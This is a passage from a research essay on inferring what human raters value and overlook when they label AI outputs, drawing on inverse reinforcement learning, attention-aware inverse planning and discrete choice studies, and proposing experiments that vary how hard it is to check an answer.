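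Developers don't know exactly which features a rater has in mind, so the paper introduces a weaker requirement called belief model covering. A developer's model covers the rater's if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the rater's model allows. For example, a rater might think only about whether an answer is "accurate", while the developer's model has separate features for dates, names and figures. The developer's model can cover the rater's if some weighted sum of its features reproduces both the answer's actual accuracy, as the rater defines it, and the accuracy the rater perceives. If the covering model is also complete, developers can use it in place of the rater's true model. Extra features make covering easier but usually make completeness harder to achieve, because they require more varied feedback.

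Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large language models, which contain many features. They prove results about when the inference works but report no experiments, and their main theory assumes that people give numerical scores instead of choosing between answers.

### Inferring what someone overlooked

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from how they act. It usually assumes that they know their situation and act almost optimally, and its conclusions can be badly wrong when they don't. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer who prefers a bakery but buys coffee at a fast-food restaurant, because they don't realise that they can reach the bakery's closed courtyard through an unlocked building. An observer who assumes that the customer knows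 about this route will wrongly conclude that they prefer fast food.

The researchers simulated this in three mazes. A person who missed the shortcuts could reach the preferred goal in only one of them. A standard program confidently inferred the wrong preference, because the person went to the other goal in two of the three mazes. A program that inferred the construal and the preference together found the right preference, because it could rely on the person's choice in the one maze where both goals seemed reachable. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 per cent inferred the right preference, and at least 98 per cent did in each of the easier cases.

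A developer could apply the same idea to labels. If a rater always rejects a wrong date when both answers are one line long, the rater evidently cares about dates. When the same rater chooses answer B, the developer has reason to think the rater missed the error.

Banerjee and colleagues assume the person's goals are known and estimate what the person tends to ignore. Their method, attention-aware inverse planning, calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each construal, multiplies this by the chance that someone with a given attentional habit would form that construal, and adds up the results. It then selects the habits that make the actions most likely. The construal mixture for graders has the same structure, except that the observed action is a choice between two answers instead of a route.

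The first test of the method used a simple driving game with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. For each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the program used 125 drives to estimate how strongly the driver tended to notice or ignore each kind of object. The estimates were accurate for cones and ice but less so for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers have good reason to consider parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving reveals less about those habits. Similarly, a rater's habits may be hard to detect from pairs where an error would be disastrous.

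The researchers also tried explaining an inattentive driver with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which could add a reward for driving on ice. The driver it inferred was more erratic, sometimes missed the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, attention-aware inverse planning recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But the simulated behaviour came from the same kind of model that was then fitted to it, and the study tested no human drivers. It therefore shows that the calculation is feasible but doesn't show that people form construals in this way.

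Rational inattention models can also be inverted to infer preferences from behaviour. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, divided YouTube users into groups and tested whether any set of preferences, combined with some penalty on attention, could explain how each group commented on popular and unpopular videos. Most groups passed this test, and the analysis gave a range of possible preferences for each group. Unlike a model where attention can be set freely for each label, this one can fail, because the same preferences and penalty have to explain behaviour in several situations. The analyst also has to know the true situation, such as how popular each video was, so a developer using the test on raters would need trusted grades for at least some of the answers.

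### Ignored or not valued

All these methods have difficulty distinguishing a rater who values accuracy but never considers it from one who considers it but doesn't care about it, because both give the same labels. In the mixture, leaving accuracy out of r_c has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. The 24 per cent in the Swiss example could therefore be the share of raters who checked the year or the share who minded that it was wrong.

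Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They split behaviour into a reward function, which is what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a rater who wants correct answers and usually picks them gives the same labels as one who wants wrong answers but picks correct ones just as often by mistake.

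Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the right one. The second explanation reverses both parts of the first, so a program to describe it is hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the rater wants nothing and just happens to give these labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observing someone in more situations may not help either. A researcher has to make assumptions about what people want or how they reason that behaviour alone cannot supply.

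Resource-rational theory supplies some assumptions of this kind, because it predicts that people will consider accuracy more when doing so takes less effort or matters more to them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this approach but think it would be extremely difficult to apply. They want to explain human biases in general as good solutions to the problems that people evolved to face. A researcher running a grading experiment has less to explain, and can set the effort required and the pay.

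Economists have met the same problem in surveys where people choose between products or jobs. They often fit a model with one class of people for every subset of attributes that someone might consider, which is effectively a mixture over construals. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* uses a version in which an ignored attribute has a weight of zero and everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight. This model can wrongly classify someone who cares only a little about an attribute as ignoring it, when zero fits their choices better than the shared weight.

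*Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) shows how much estimates of inattention can depend on assumptions about taste. Community health workers chose between jobs that differed in six attributes, so each worker could have attended to any of 64 subsets of them. A model that assumed everyone had the same tastes implied that all the workers had ignored salary. When the researchers let tastes vary from person to person, that estimate fell to zero and the model fitted better. The estimated share who ignored workload fell too, but only from 83 to 68 per cent. The salary result is uncertain because workers may have misread the pay levels, but both analyses used the same choices and differed only in their assumptions about taste.

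A developer who corrects preference labels has to make a similar assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. The risk is greater when correcting for length than when correcting for a wrong date, because hardly anyone wants a wrong date.

### How an experiment could tell them apart

The most direct test is to make checking easier. Suppose researchers give raters a reliable page that states the year, and this raises the share who consider correctness from 24 to 80 per cent. The mixture then predicts 73 votes for A instead of 30. If the raters who chose B knew about the error and did not mind it, the page should make no difference.

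Testing several levels of effort would give more information than testing two. Suppose a rater looks up the year when it takes one minute but not when it takes three. If the rater's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the earlier calculation implies that a correct grade is worth between 1.11 and 3.33 dollars to the rater. The experiment would measure how much the rater values accuracy, while the labels alone show only whether accuracy affected the verdict.

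Raising the bonus is less informative on its own, because a rater may check only to earn it, or may lack the skill or time to check no matter how large it is.

Reading records can narrow down the possible construals. If a rater never uncovered the sentence with the year in it, the researcher can rule out every construal that includes that claim. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* describes some models of consumer choice that already use such records, letting the weight of a product's attribute depend on whether the person looked at it. It also reports that people use up to 20 per cent more of the attribute information when the task gives them an incentive to choose according to their real preferences. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, combined eye tracking with a choice experiment to find out whether people take in additional information when a decision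 is already complex. A grading study could likewise record what raters read as checking becomes harder.

Records of what a rater read cannot show on their own whether the rater missed the error or didn't care about it, because a rater who doesn't care about the year has no reason to read that sentence either. Researchers could therefore ask for a second verdict after showing the rater both dates and the evidence for 1971. A rater who switches to A probably overlooked the error or couldn't check it. One who keeps choosing B, and can say which date is right, is more likely to prefer the longer answer despite its mistake. Some people may stick to their first choice to be consistent, so another group should see the evidence before giving any verdict.

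The researchers could then fit the mixture to labels from the easiest and hardest checking conditions and predict the labels from the conditions in between. The values of the features would have to stay the same across conditions. Only the probabilities of the construals could change, by the amount that the measured checking times imply.
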